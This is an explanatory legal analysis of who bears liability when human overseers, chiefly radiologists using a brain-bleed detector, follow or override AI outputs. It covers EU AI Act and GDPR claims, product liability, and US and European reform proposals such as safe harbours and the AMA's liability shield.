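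Some states treat violations of agency rules differently from violations of statutes. In *Chambers v. St. Mary's School* (1998), which Bexis quotes on a blog about drug and device law, the Ohio Supreme Court held that violating an administrative rule is not negligence per se. It worried that the number and complexity of such rules could "open the floodgates to litigation". Agencies write some of the rules on AI oversight, including the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions. In a state that followed Ohio, violating such a rule would not be negligence per se, but a plaintiff could still offer the violation as evidence of negligence.

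Complying with a statute helps a defendant less than violating it hurts. Under section 16 of the Restatement, compliance is evidence of care, but a jury can still find that the defendant should have done more. A hospital that gives its radiologists the training and full override authority a statute requires might still be negligent if it allows them only thirty seconds per scan. Similarly, the fact that the statute allows overrides is weak evidence that a radiologist made a particular override carefully.

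Under Section 16, a defendant also isn't negligent for omitting a precaution that would have required violating a statute. If a statute actually forbade radiologists to report a bleed they couldn't see themselves, a court following the Restatement couldn't hold them liable for rejecting the software's flag, however accurate the software was.

Federal law can also bar a state claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the most demanding federal review of medical devices, generally bars state claims that would impose different or additional safety requirements on the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that reached the market by a quicker route, for devices substantially equivalent to an existing product. Most AI software for radiology has taken the quicker route, so patients can usually still sue the company.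 Where federal law bars the claim against the company, it does not protect the radiologist, who may then be the most obvious person left to sue.

### Claims for breach of the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't itself give injured people a claim for damages, as Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* notes. The German book *Private Enforcement im digitalen Binnenmarkt* lists three ways EU rules can lead to private claims. A claim can come directly from EU law, or a national court can either treat the EU rule as a protective statute or use it to define a duty of care under national law.

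The last of these fits most easily with ordinary negligence law. *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal* (Rimkute, 2025) argues that the AI Act in effect defines due care for the companies that develop and use AI. A judge could therefore treat a hospital's failure to train its radiologists as strong evidence of negligence. English courts can use British regulation similarly. Berz explains that breaching a statutory duty doesn't by itself create a private claim in England, but a hospital that knowingly bought an unapproved device would struggle to show that it had met the standard of care.

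Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, a person who breaches a statute that protects someone else may have to compensate them. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Federal Court of Justice asks whether the statute at least partly aims to protect individuals against the violation of a specific legal interest, and whether allowing a claim would fit the wider system of liability.

German lawyers disagree about which duties in the AI Act pass this test. Article 13, for example, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. Most of the literature treats it as a protective statute, but Sierek disagrees in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis*, because the recitals emphasise the provider's duty to the deployer and because providers could otherwise owe compensation for purely financial losses to an unforeseeable number of people.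 Sierek thinks it is usually enough that the deployer can sue the provider under their contract.

These objections are weaker for Article 14, at least when the victim is a stroke patient. Article 14 expressly aims to reduce risks to health and safety, and those risks fall on patients rather than hospitals. German law already compensates people for negligent bodily injury under section 823(1), so treating Article 14 as a protective statute wouldn't create liability for a new kind of loss. It would mainly make it easier to show what the defendant should have done. The dispute matters more for a refused loan applicant, whose loss is purely financial.

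Berz thinks that a serious breach of a deployer's duty could support a claim under section 823(2) if the duty protects patients, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within that protection. This claim would be against the hospital. Articles 14 and 26 impose no duties on an employed radiologist, so a claim against the radiologist would have to be for ordinary negligence.

### What EU law requires of national courts

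Member states can generally choose how to enforce EU law, but under the principle of effectiveness their rules must not undermine it. The EU Court of Justice has sometimes held that this principle requires member states to allow private claims. In *Courage* (2001) and *Manfredi* (2006), it allowed people to claim damages for breaches of competition law even though public authorities also enforced it. In *Muñoz* (2002), it let a fruit trader enforce EU marketing rules against a competitor. In a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, it required member states to give car buyers a claim over illegal emissions devices. But in *Genil 48* (2013) and *TÜV Rheinland* (2017), it largely left the consequences of a breach to national law.

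Sierek infers from these cases that member states must provide private claims if authorities can't easily detect breaches, or if the rule governs how private parties treat each other and would be ineffective without such claims. Sierek lists Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act among the provisions that probably qualify. This is plausible, because a regulator rarely sees how a hospital's radiologists handle flags. But Sierek stresses that EU law demands a balanced minimum of effectiveness rather than the maximum, so not every affected person needs a claim against every company involved.

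Rimkute argues that the principle may also require courts to presume facts that the victim can't prove. The main authority is *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), about a patient who fell ill after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. The Court held that national law couldn't require medical research as proof or exclude circumstantial evidence, but it rejected any rule that certain facts always establish causation. The judgment therefore supports letting a judge infer from the evidence that poor oversight caused an injury, but not an automatic presumption that it did.

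The principle of effectiveness might also protect people who override AI. A national court that treated every override of a correct output as negligent would discourage people from using a power that EU law requires them to have. A radiologist could argue that such a rule undermines Article 14. This argument is an extrapolation from the cases above, none of which involved a liability rule that discouraged oversight. It would be fairly strong against an automatic rule, but weak against a finding that a radiologist read a particular scan carelessly.

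### Damages under the GDPR

Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR has its own claim for damages. Article 82 lets people claim for financial or other harm from any infringement of the regulation. Sierek considers it broad enough that EU law doesn't require member states to add further claims, though they may. The Court of Justice has held that claimants must prove they suffered damage because of the infringement.

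In the earlier lending example, nervous loan officers followed 198 of the software's 200 recommended refusals, including 28 for applicants they thought creditworthy. If those decisions were solely automated and no exception applied, the lender infringed Article 22 in all 198 cases. But only the 28 applicants could readily argue that real human involvement would have got them a loan. If one of those 28 borrowed €20,000 elsewhere for a year at 9% interest instead of 6%, the loss would be about €600. The other 170 might claim for distress, but they would have to prove it.

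Article 82 therefore makes it more expensive for the lender to let its officers defer to the software. But the amounts are small. Even if each of the 28 applicants lost €600 and sued successfully, the lender would owe €16,800, so the threat of a regulator's fine is probably a stronger deterrent. The lender, not its officers, would owe this money, so the officers would still have a personal reason to defer unless the lender changed how it treated overrides.

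### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault claims involving AI easier to prove. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's breach of the AI Act caused the damage (Taylor Wessing, 2024), though the defendant could have rebutted the presumption. Article 4 of the proposal listed the breaches that could trigger the presumption against the provider of a high-risk system, including failure to design the system so that people could effectively oversee it.

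The presumption did not work well for missing oversight, because the proposal required it to be reasonably likely that the defendant's fault had influenced the AI system's output. If software flags a bleed that isn't there and has no override function, the missing function prevents the radiologist from correcting the false flag but does not cause it.

The directive probably wouldn't have covered the stroke case anyway. Recital 15 excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that one could trace the damage to the person's conduct, so causation was no harder to prove than without AI. Berz objects that clinicians can't be expected to understand and question a system that may rely on spurious correlations.

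The recital is right about part of the causal chain, since it is easy to see how a report of "no bleed" leads to t-PA. But suppose a patient sues the software company, alleging that a confusing display led the radiologist to accept a false flag. The patient must prove that the radiologist would have rejected the flag if the display had been clearer. A presumption would have helped the patient, but the recital excluded the case because a radiologist had made the decision.

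The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer writes that no successor is planned. Rimkute believes the withdrawal matters little, because national courts already have similar tools. One is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer fault from an accident that normally wouldn't happen without fault, such as a wheel coming off a moving car. Courts can also infer that evidence a party withholds would have hurt that party's case.

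Berz is more sceptical about *res ipsa loquitur*, because even validated AI systems make mistakes and several parties may control them. This seems right for a bleed detector. If half of its flags are false in normal use, one more false flag is very weak evidence that anybody was careless. The inference from withheld evidence is more promising, because it doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong.

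### When a system that people can't oversee is defective

From 9 December 2026, some patients will also be able to bring a claim without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software. It applies to products first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, so it won't normally cover a bleed detector that a hospital installed in 2025.

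Member states must implement the directive through national law. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reached parliament in February. It was still there in June, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

The directive excludes damage to *property* used exclusively for professional purposes. Rimkute describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering products used in professional settings. A patient injured by a hospital's software can still claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a refused loan applicant can't.

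A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The clearest case would be a bleed detector that automatically blocks the order for t-PA and gives the radiologist no way to cancel a false flag. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, courts will presume the software is defective if a patient proves that it violates the article, because Article 14 aims to prevent this kind of harm. Until then, the patient can rely on the safety people are entitled to expect, since few would expect software to withhold stroke treatment with nobody able to stop it.

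Suppose instead that the radiologist can reject the flag, but the software displays "87" without explaining that the number isn't the probability of a bleed. The court has to consider the product's presentation, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. If the company could have predicted that radiologists would misread it, the software may well be defective.

The claim against the company is weaker if the software is clear and easy to override, but the hospital gives its radiologists thirty seconds per scan. The company can then blame the hospital's staffing, unless it marketed the software for use at that pace. A single false flag doesn't prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect perfect accuracy. Releasing a better detector later doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

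The patient also has to prove that the defect caused the injury. If the software had no override function but the radiologist believed the flag, the missing function made no difference. Under the directive, however, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. It can also presume a defect or causation if the patient shows that either is likely but would be excessively difficult to prove, for instance because of technical complexity. The company can rebut each presumption, perhaps with the radiologist's statement that they agreed with the flag. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective.

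If the software is defective, the company can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error, because under Article 13 a third party's conduct doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The company may still be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. Article 13 makes it harder for the company to use the radiologist as a moral crumple zone, but the radiologist can still be liable because the directive leaves national negligence claims in place.

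The directive is much less useful to a patient whose radiologist rejected a correct flag. That patient might argue that radiologists had learned to ignore the software because of its constant false alarms, and that a product meant to prevent harm had therefore failed. A court might agree if the false discovery rate was far higher than the company had stated. Usually, though, the software will have worked as intended. A manufacturer may therefore share the blame when a radiologist follows a false flag, but probably not when one overrides a correct flag. The new directive never mentions radiologists, but it could give them another reason to defer to the software.

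### Four radiologists in court

Four radiologists might make decisions that turn out to be wrong, two by accepting a false flag and two by rejecting a correct one. A court can treat all four consistently if it examines what each radiologist did with the flag before considering what later evidence showed.

| The radiologist | Breach of the standard of care? | What may decide the case |
|---|---|---|
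| Followed the flag after review | Probably not | Whether other evidence clearly contradicted the flag |
| Followed the flag without review | Probably | Whether a proper review would have changed the report |
| Overrode the flag with reasons | Probably not, if the reasons are sound | Whether the reasons fit what was visible at the time |
| Overrode the flag without reasons | Uncertain | Whether the radiologist can show that they considered the flag |

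Suppose the radiologist reviewed the scan, saw a faint bright area where the software had flagged a bleed, and accepted the flag. Berz considers reliance on AI reasonable when conventional evidence independently supports its output. But if the software highlights an area that doesn't fit the suspected diagnosis, Berz thinks a doctor who fails to check the output by conventional means could be liable. Without such a warning sign, the patient may do better to sue the manufacturer, provided the software was defective.

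If the radiologist followed the AI's flag without reviewing the scan, carelessness is easy to prove, especially if time stamps show that nobody opened it. In the United States, violating a statute that required a reading would establish breach. Causation is harder to prove. If there is a 60% chance that a competent radiologist would have studied this scan and accepted the flag anyway, the patient normally loses, because a proper review probably wouldn't have helped. If the chance is only 30%, the patient can prove this part of causation, but still has to show that t-PA would have worked.

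The careless radiologist may therefore escape liability simply because the scan was difficult. A regulator could still act under the AI Act, but only against the hospital, for instance for giving its radiologists too little support to review the flags.

Suppose the radiologist overrode the AI and wrote that the flagged area was calcium and looked the same on last year's scan, but later evidence shows a small bleed beside it. If a reasonable radiologist could have read the scan that way, there was no breach. The note is good evidence because the radiologist wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. But it can also help the patient's case. If last year's scan shows no calcium, the note proves that the radiologist either didn't check or made a serious mistake, and the legal power to override the AI doesn't excuse either.

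The AI Act doesn't require overseers to record reasons, so overriding the AI without explanation isn't in itself a breach. A radiologist may have spent five minutes studying the area the AI flagged before typing "no bleed". A court should let the radiologist explain the decision, and test the explanation against the viewing records and earlier scans. It could also ask an expert to read the scan without knowing what happened to the patient.

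An explanation first given after the lawsuit, when the radiologist knows which facts matter, is less convincing than a note from the same night. Berz would extend the reasoning about missing AI logs to missing notes on how a clinician weighed the AI's advice. That reasoning is stronger if hospital policy or professional rules required such a note. If the viewing records show that the radiologist closed the scan after four seconds, and they can't explain why the flag looked false, the court can reasonably infer that they never considered the flag.

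## Proposals for making the two sets of rules compatible

Judges can treat overrides sensibly case by case, but a radiologist has to decide whether to act on an AI system's flag before any court rules on that decision. Lawyers, legislators and doctors' organisations, mostly American, have therefore proposed clearer rules. Some want to protect overseers who reject an AI system's output for a good reason. Others want the hospital or the software company to pay for mistakes, and a few would no longer require a person to check every case.

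### A safe harbour for recorded reasons

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they followed specified steps. A statute could protect a radiologist who opened the scan, examined the flagged area and wrote down a reason for rejecting the flag before anyone knew the patient's outcome. Berz's duty to explain an override is similar, but a judge would decide afterwards whether the explanation was good enough, whereas under a safe harbour the radiologist would know in advance what was required.

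In the brain-bleed case, a radiologist who explained the override by noting calcium in the same place on last year's scan would win even if there was also a small bleed. A radiologist who gave no reason would have to defend the override under ordinary negligence law.

The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much protection is enough. An overseer trying to minimise their own liability overrides the AI when they think the chance that it is wrong is greater than O / (O + F), where O is the chance of liability after a wrong override and F is the chance of liability after wrongly following the AI. The first row uses the earlier figures for a flagged bleed, and the others show the effect a safe harbour might have.

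| Protection for overrides | O | F | How sure the radiologist must be to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Partial | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Enough to equalise the risks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Complete immunity | 0 | 0.05 | 0% |

Complete immunity for overriding the AI goes too far. If overriding carries no legal risk and following the AI carries some, a radiologist who thinks only about lawsuits will reject any flag they doubt at all. The danger is smaller if the radiologist minds being found liable exactly as much as they mind an injury to the patient, because their threshold for rejecting a flag would be 49%. Still, it would be safer to give the same protection to a radiologist who studies the scan, accepts the flag and records why.

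Recording reasons could easily become a formality. Once a note protects radiologists from lawsuits, they will write one every time, and reporting software could insert "consistent with calcification" with one click. A language model could also write a convincing reason for whatever conclusion the radiologist had already reached. Hospitals can check the notes against the scans. A second radiologist could review 50 randomly chosen overrides a month, and if 10 of the notes describe calcium that isn't there, the hospital has found the problem before a patient sues. A court could also refuse protection when the reason doesn't fit the image. This would make the safe harbour less certain for radiologists, but protecting invented reasons would be worse.

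It might also protect radiologists who make bad overrides. If radiologists reject 100 flags for recorded reasons and 10 of the flags were correct, 10 patients may suffer a hemorrhage and receive no compensation. The law could avoid this by protecting the radiologist personally while letting the patient claim damages from the hospital. Because an employer's vicarious liability normally depends on the employee's negligence, the statute would have to state that the hospital is still liable. Doctors at American Veterans Affairs hospitals already have roughly this protection, since patients must sue the federal government instead of the doctor. But a hospital that pays for every wrong override has a reason to discourage its radiologists from overriding at all.

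### Protection from the employer

California's legislature tried to deal with that pressure in 2026 with AB 2575, a bill tracked by CalMatters that would have prohibited employers from retaliating against health workers for using their professional judgment. California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026) analyses a March version that would have barred employers from punishing workers either for overriding technology when they judged this appropriate for the patient or for complying with technology the employer had provided or approved. The bill's author argued that employers push health workers to defer to AI, and that the workers then risk blame when its recommendations fail.

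AB 2575 would also have changed what software companies and hospitals could argue in court. A *superseding cause* is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Suppose a careless software company sells a bleed detector that produces a false flag, the radiologist accepts it, and the patient goes without t-PA. The company might argue that the radiologist's failure to override was a superseding cause and that the company therefore owed nothing. The bill would have prohibited that defence, though the March version would still have let the company present evidence of the radiologist's share of the fault. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and the radiologist's share at 30%, the company could try to reduce its share to $700,000.

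The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. A similar federal bill has made no recorded progress since Senator Edward Markey introduced it in October 2025. According to Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*, the federal bill would require employers to allow timely overrides, train their staff, set up an oversight committee and limit the sharing of data that identifies who overrode the AI.

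Neither bill would do much to protect a radiologist sued over a wrong override. The hospital couldn't dismiss the radiologist for an override the bill protected, but the patient could still sue. Congress.wiki warns that override logs could be disclosed in malpractice cases under the federal bill. A law that encourages overrides and has them recorded, without changing how courts treat them, might even make the radiologist more nervous.

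Hospitals could reasonably object that they need to be able to discipline a radiologist who keeps rejecting correct AI flags. The March version of AB 2575 made this difficult because its protection depended on whether the worker judged the override appropriate. Requiring that judgment to be *reasonable* would let a hospital discipline a radiologist for a pattern of careless overrides, but not for a sensible override that turned out badly.

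### Guidance, error rates and a first reading

Professional bodies could give radiologists some certainty without waiting for a statute. Price has suggested, according to AuntMinnie, that doctors encourage their professional organisations to evaluate the algorithms used in their field. A radiology society could also publish advice on when to depart from them. For a flagged bleed, it might advise that a radiologist can reject the flag without a second reading if the same bright area appears on an earlier scan, but should otherwise get one unless the delay would rule out t-PA. A court would then have more specific guidance to apply than the general practice of competent radiologists.

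Professional bodies, however, disagree about who should be liable. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the authorities that license and discipline American doctors. Speaking to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association objected to federation principles that, in his description, make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor and one of Price's co-authors, told Law360 that the emphasis on physicians was surprising, and that hospitals which buy or introduce AI badly should bear some of the liability. Guidance also goes out of date when the software changes. It would last longer if it specified how to check a flag and left accuracy figures to a separate document that the society could revise after each update.

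Error rates could help defendants at trial, because participants in the jury experiment were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI's flags were false. A better reason to show them is that AI developers can design both the medical recommendations and the record on which liability will later depend, as Chan (2026) points out in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans, of which 20 show a bleed. The software company can choose how sensitive to make its detector.

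| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 18 | 20 |
| Bleeds missed by the software | 2 | 0 |
| False flags | 18 | 180 |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 90% |

The company may prefer the sensitive setting because its software then never misses a bleed, so any unreported bleed is one that the software flagged and the radiologist rejected. The setting might be good for patients, since it finds two more bleeds, but it also gives the radiologist ten times as many false flags to reject. A jury that sees only the one correct flag will think the warning was much stronger than it was. If a judge admits the false discovery rate, the jury learns that nine out of ten flags were false.

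A single average error rate could also mislead a jury in the radiologist's favor. The software may be right far more often about large, obvious bleeds than about faint ones, and a radiologist who missed an obvious bleed shouldn't benefit from false alarms about faint ones. The court should therefore ask for the error rate among similar flags if the hospital has enough cases to calculate it.

Htin would have people record their own judgment before seeing the AI's output, because high-stakes systems should sometimes slow people down deliberately. This role for the overseer draws on work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price. In Htin's example, judges enter their reasoning before a sentencing system shows them its risk score, and the system then prompts them to reconcile any difference. A radiologist would similarly have to report "no bleed", then see the flag, then explain the final decision. The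 double-reading experiment suggests that this might make jurors more lenient. It would also leave a time-stamped record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the flag.

The extra reading takes time, and the AI's result is difficult to hide. Some bleed detectors move flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's list, which helps stroke patients get treatment sooner. A radiologist who receives a scan out of turn can then guess that the software flagged it. Ending this prioritization would not be worth the delay for stroke patients. The hospital might do better to keep it and have a second radiologist, who gets scans in no particular order, read those where the first one disagrees with the software.

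### The AMA's liability shield

The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, wants to move much of the liability away from the overseer. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes the underlying complaint that doctors are in a "no-win" position if they have to rely on opaque tools while remaining fully accountable for the outcome.

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA reasons that doctors can't be the only protection against AI's mistakes when they don't control much of its development and deployment (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*), in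 which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. A software company could use such a clause to pass the cost of a lawsuit to the hospital or practice that bought its product.

In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose performance data and product limitations. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular AI product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for the product's harmful errors.

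Under some existing law, however, a software developer can avoid liability through a contract that leaves final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama, involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer's licensing agreement protected it in this way.

In the brain-bleed case, the shield would protect a radiologist who follows a false flag. The patient would have to claim against the software company, and perhaps against the hospital if it required the software. The shield probably wouldn't protect a radiologist who rejects a correct flag, because the AI product didn't cause that injury. The proposal would therefore reduce the risk of liability for deferring to the AI, but not for wrongly overriding it.

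This shield would change little for false flags, because patients who miss out on t-PA rarely sue anyway. It could have a much larger effect when the software gives an all-clear and the radiologist suspects a bleed, because it could make radiologists less likely to correct the software's mistakes. In the earlier model, a self-protecting radiologist without the shield would report the bleed if they thought there was at least a 9% chance that the software was wrong. If the shield removed all liability for accepting the all-clear, that threshold would rise to 100%, so the radiologist would never contradict the software. For a radiologist who minds liability and patient injury equally, the threshold would rise from 41% to 51%.

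The AMA could answer that accepting an all-clear without question isn't using the software "as intended". If the instructions require the radiologist to read every scan independently, someone who skips that reading should lose the shield. This answer works well for a radiologist who never opened the scan, but less well for one who saw something suspicious and accepted the all-clear anyway, because nobody else may ever know. The first reading before the AI result would help here too, since the radiologist's suspicion would already be recorded.

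Patients might also find it harder to get compensation. Cohen told Medical Brief that a patient may struggle to show a fault in an AI product, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the outcome, and that the parties may blame each other. Existing contracts may also reallocate liability between them. Compulsory insurance would ensure that a software company can pay, but the patient would still have to win the case. Requiring companies to disclose performance data, as the AMA demands, would make that somewhat easier.

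Neither hospitals nor device makers are eager to take over the liability. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, according to Bettelheim, while the device makers' trade group AdvaMed opposes extra monitoring duties that apply regardless of a product's risk. Coalition for Health AI head Brian Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, also quotes him as saying that in most states the health care provider is the liable party when a tool it uses harms a patient. Surgeons are less united than the AMA's campaign suggests. In the focus groups that Medical Economics describes, they generally accepted that final responsibility was theirs, and only some wanted to share it when they had followed the AI's instructions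 properly.

### Htin's three duties

Htin would keep negligence law but make it depend less on what the overseer did at the last moment.

The first duty falls on the deployer, which would be negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the work around what people can do. A hospital would have to show its radiologists when a scan is unlike the software's training data and which parts of the image influenced the flag, and train them on how the software fails. Htin models this duty on American rules for train control systems, which require training on the limits of automation, and cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in Indonesia as a warning. The plane's autothrottle malfunctioned, and the pilots, used to a reliable system, did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

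The second duty requires the developer to show that its system is technically robust. If the system causes a harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it proved that it had followed a recognised risk-management process, such as the framework published by NIST, the American standards agency. Htin justifies this by arguing that liability should rest on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In an invented example, a developer might spend $2 million on showing why its software flags a scan, while 500 hospitals working it out for themselves at $20,000 each would spend $10 million.

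Developers and deployers would share the third duty, to keep monitoring the system after its release. Deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and developers would have to fix faults that they knew or should have known about. If the database showed that a bleed detector often mistook calcium for blood, its developer couldn't later claim that the mistake was unforeseeable.

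When a radiologist follows an incorrect flag, these duties would shift the court's attention to the training, the display and the developer's records. They would offer less protection to a radiologist who rejects a correct flag. If the hospital never explained what the software was good at, it shares the fault, but if it did everything right, the radiologist is judged by the ordinary standard of care. Htin recognises that overseers can be blamed for either choice, citing a social worker who overrides a risk score before a tragedy, but the three duties are mostly designed for people who trust the machine too much.

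A developer can also complete every document in the NIST framework and still sell a poor product, such as a bleed detector whose flags are 90% false. Htin partly meets this objection by treating compliance as *prima facie* evidence of care, which counts unless the other side produces better evidence. A patient could therefore use test results to rebut the developer's paperwork. The claim that a hospital's breach would be "mathematically evident" if it skipped a design step to save money is harder to accept. Under Learned Hand's formula, the patient would still have to show how much the missing step would have reduced the risk, and nobody has measured that for most of these steps.

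### Treating everyone involved as one enterprise

*Strict liability* means that a defendant has to pay for harm even if nobody was careless. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes holding physicians, hospitals and the manufacturers of clinical AI strictly liable as a single enterprise. The patient wouldn't have to prove which of them made the mistake. According to the article, this should help patients recover compensation and give all of the defendants a strong incentive to take care.

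If applied to both mistakes in the brain-bleed case, the proposal would treat wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it alike. Its main advantage here is that the enterprise would then prefer whichever choice harms fewer patients. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, overriding every flag harms 20 patients and following every flag harms 80. If each injured patient received $1 million, overriding would cost the enterprise $20 million and following $80 million, so it would want its radiologists to override.

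But strict liability works only if patients find out that a false flag kept them from getting t-PA. Suppose all 20 patients who had a hemorrhage file claims, but only 5% of the 80 who missed out on t-PA do. Following the flags would then cost the enterprise $4 million and overriding them $20 million, so it would rather have its radiologists defer. More than a quarter of the patients who missed out on t-PA would have to claim for overriding to be cheaper. Strict liability would therefore need a duty to tell patients when a later review finds such an error.

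Htin opposes strict liability for other reasons. It would make developers pay for rare failures they couldn't foresee and for other people's misuse, which might discourage innovation and open-source development in particular. Htin also thinks a continuing duty to monitor suits systems that change after release better than strict liability does. The objection about misuse applies less to the enterprise proposal, because the hospital and the physicians share the cost. They could agree their shares in advance and insure them. But a blameless radiologist would have to help pay for somebody else's error, which is the opposite of what the AMA wants.

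There may be no single best rule. In Chan's model, each of several rules can be optimal, including no liability, negligence, strict liability and a safe harbour. Which one is best depends partly on what the record can show about each party's contribution. This fits the brain-bleed case, where the record shows quite clearly that a flag was rejected but gives very little evidence of a missed chance of treatment.

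Bauer proposes using contracts instead of a new liability rule. A company that supplies human oversight could promise to pay its client a large sum if the oversight fails, a promise that a company with merely formal oversight couldn't afford to make. If a failure costs a hospital €100,000 and the hospital can prove it only half the time, the promised sum has to be at least €200,000 (€100,000 / 0.5) to cover the loss on average. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that far exceeds the loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason to allow it. The numbers come from a calibrated model rather than from contracts, and the article discloses that Bauer runs a firm that advises companies on compliance. The payment would go to the hospital, so the injured patient would still need a negligence claim.

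### Replacing the check on each case

Green proposes that institutions oversee algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

A hospital could do something similar by testing whether its radiologists catch planted errors before it starts using a bleed detector. If they caught few, the hospital would have to change the arrangement or not use the software. After an injury, the court would look first at the hospital's evidence, and the radiologist would no longer be the only safeguard. Such a review can't catch an individual false flag. Green would answer that a person who can't reliably catch one either is no real protection, and that requiring such a person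 makes a bad system look safe.

Utah is testing Doctronic's AI system, which renews prescriptions without a clinician checking each decision. When the state announced the test in January 2026, the plan was for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the software would renew prescriptions in that class alone. According to Tanner, Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability, and sees the insurance as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some liability.

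If those doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 mistakes. Many would be harmless, but the insurer has a good reason to keep checking after the doctors stop.

If a hospital used a bleed detector this way, no radiologist could override the flag, and an injured patient would claim against the company and its insurer. But renewing a prescription is a much easier case, because a doctor has already chosen the drug, the patient has already taken it, and there is usually time to correct a mistake, which there may not be with a stroke patient.

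The AMA opposes this direction. At its annual meeting in June 2026, delegates adopted policies stating that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. In a resolution submitted in March (AMA, 2026), members cited Doctronic and asked for model legislation against substituting AI for physicians in prescribing. But an essay described in Medical Economics (2026) suggests that AI might be ready to outperform physicians in tasks such as diagnosing and recommending treatment, and that physicians may one day hold it back. If that happens, the AMA's position will protect physicians' role more than it protects patients.

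The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), drafted by the Cicero Institute, a think tank, for states that want to go further, would let autonomous AI providers practise under a two-year provisional licence. Patients would have to acknowledge that they were using an AI provider. Companies that substantially complied with the rules of this trial period would get a safe harbour from liability. An injured patient might then have neither a doctor nor a company to sue, so a state that adopted the bill would also need compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

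Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR would make it hard for European hospitals to follow either model.

### Self-driving cars

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person behind the wheel of a self-driving car is the "user-in-charge". While an authorised self-driving feature is on, they are immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and a company authorised by the government answers to the regulator for it instead. The user remains responsible for other things, such as insurance.

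The immunity covers only criminal prosecution. For injuries, the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer pay the victim if the car caused an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or a person failed before getting paid. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

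The car may also prompt the user to take over. The immunity then lasts for a transition period and ends whether or not the user has taken control. This is the weakest part of the arrangement, because people are bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene. Htin discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The British Act tries to avoid this problem by requiring a prompt that the user can notice, enough time to respond, and a car that can deal safely with a user who doesn't.

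In radiology, software that detects bleeds could report most scans alone and pass the difficult ones to a radiologist. The radiologist would be liable only for the scans they received, and an insurer would pay for mistakes on the rest. This divides responsibility more clearly than asking one person to supervise everything, but it depends on the software correctly identifying difficult scans, and a scan it misread with high confidence would not reach the radiologist.

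### When pilots have to follow the machine

Aviation rules normally require pilots to obey a machine, the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS, even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. TCAS detects nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend, and seconds later their TCAS instructed them to climb. They followed the controller, while the DHL crew descended as their own TCAS had instructed. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

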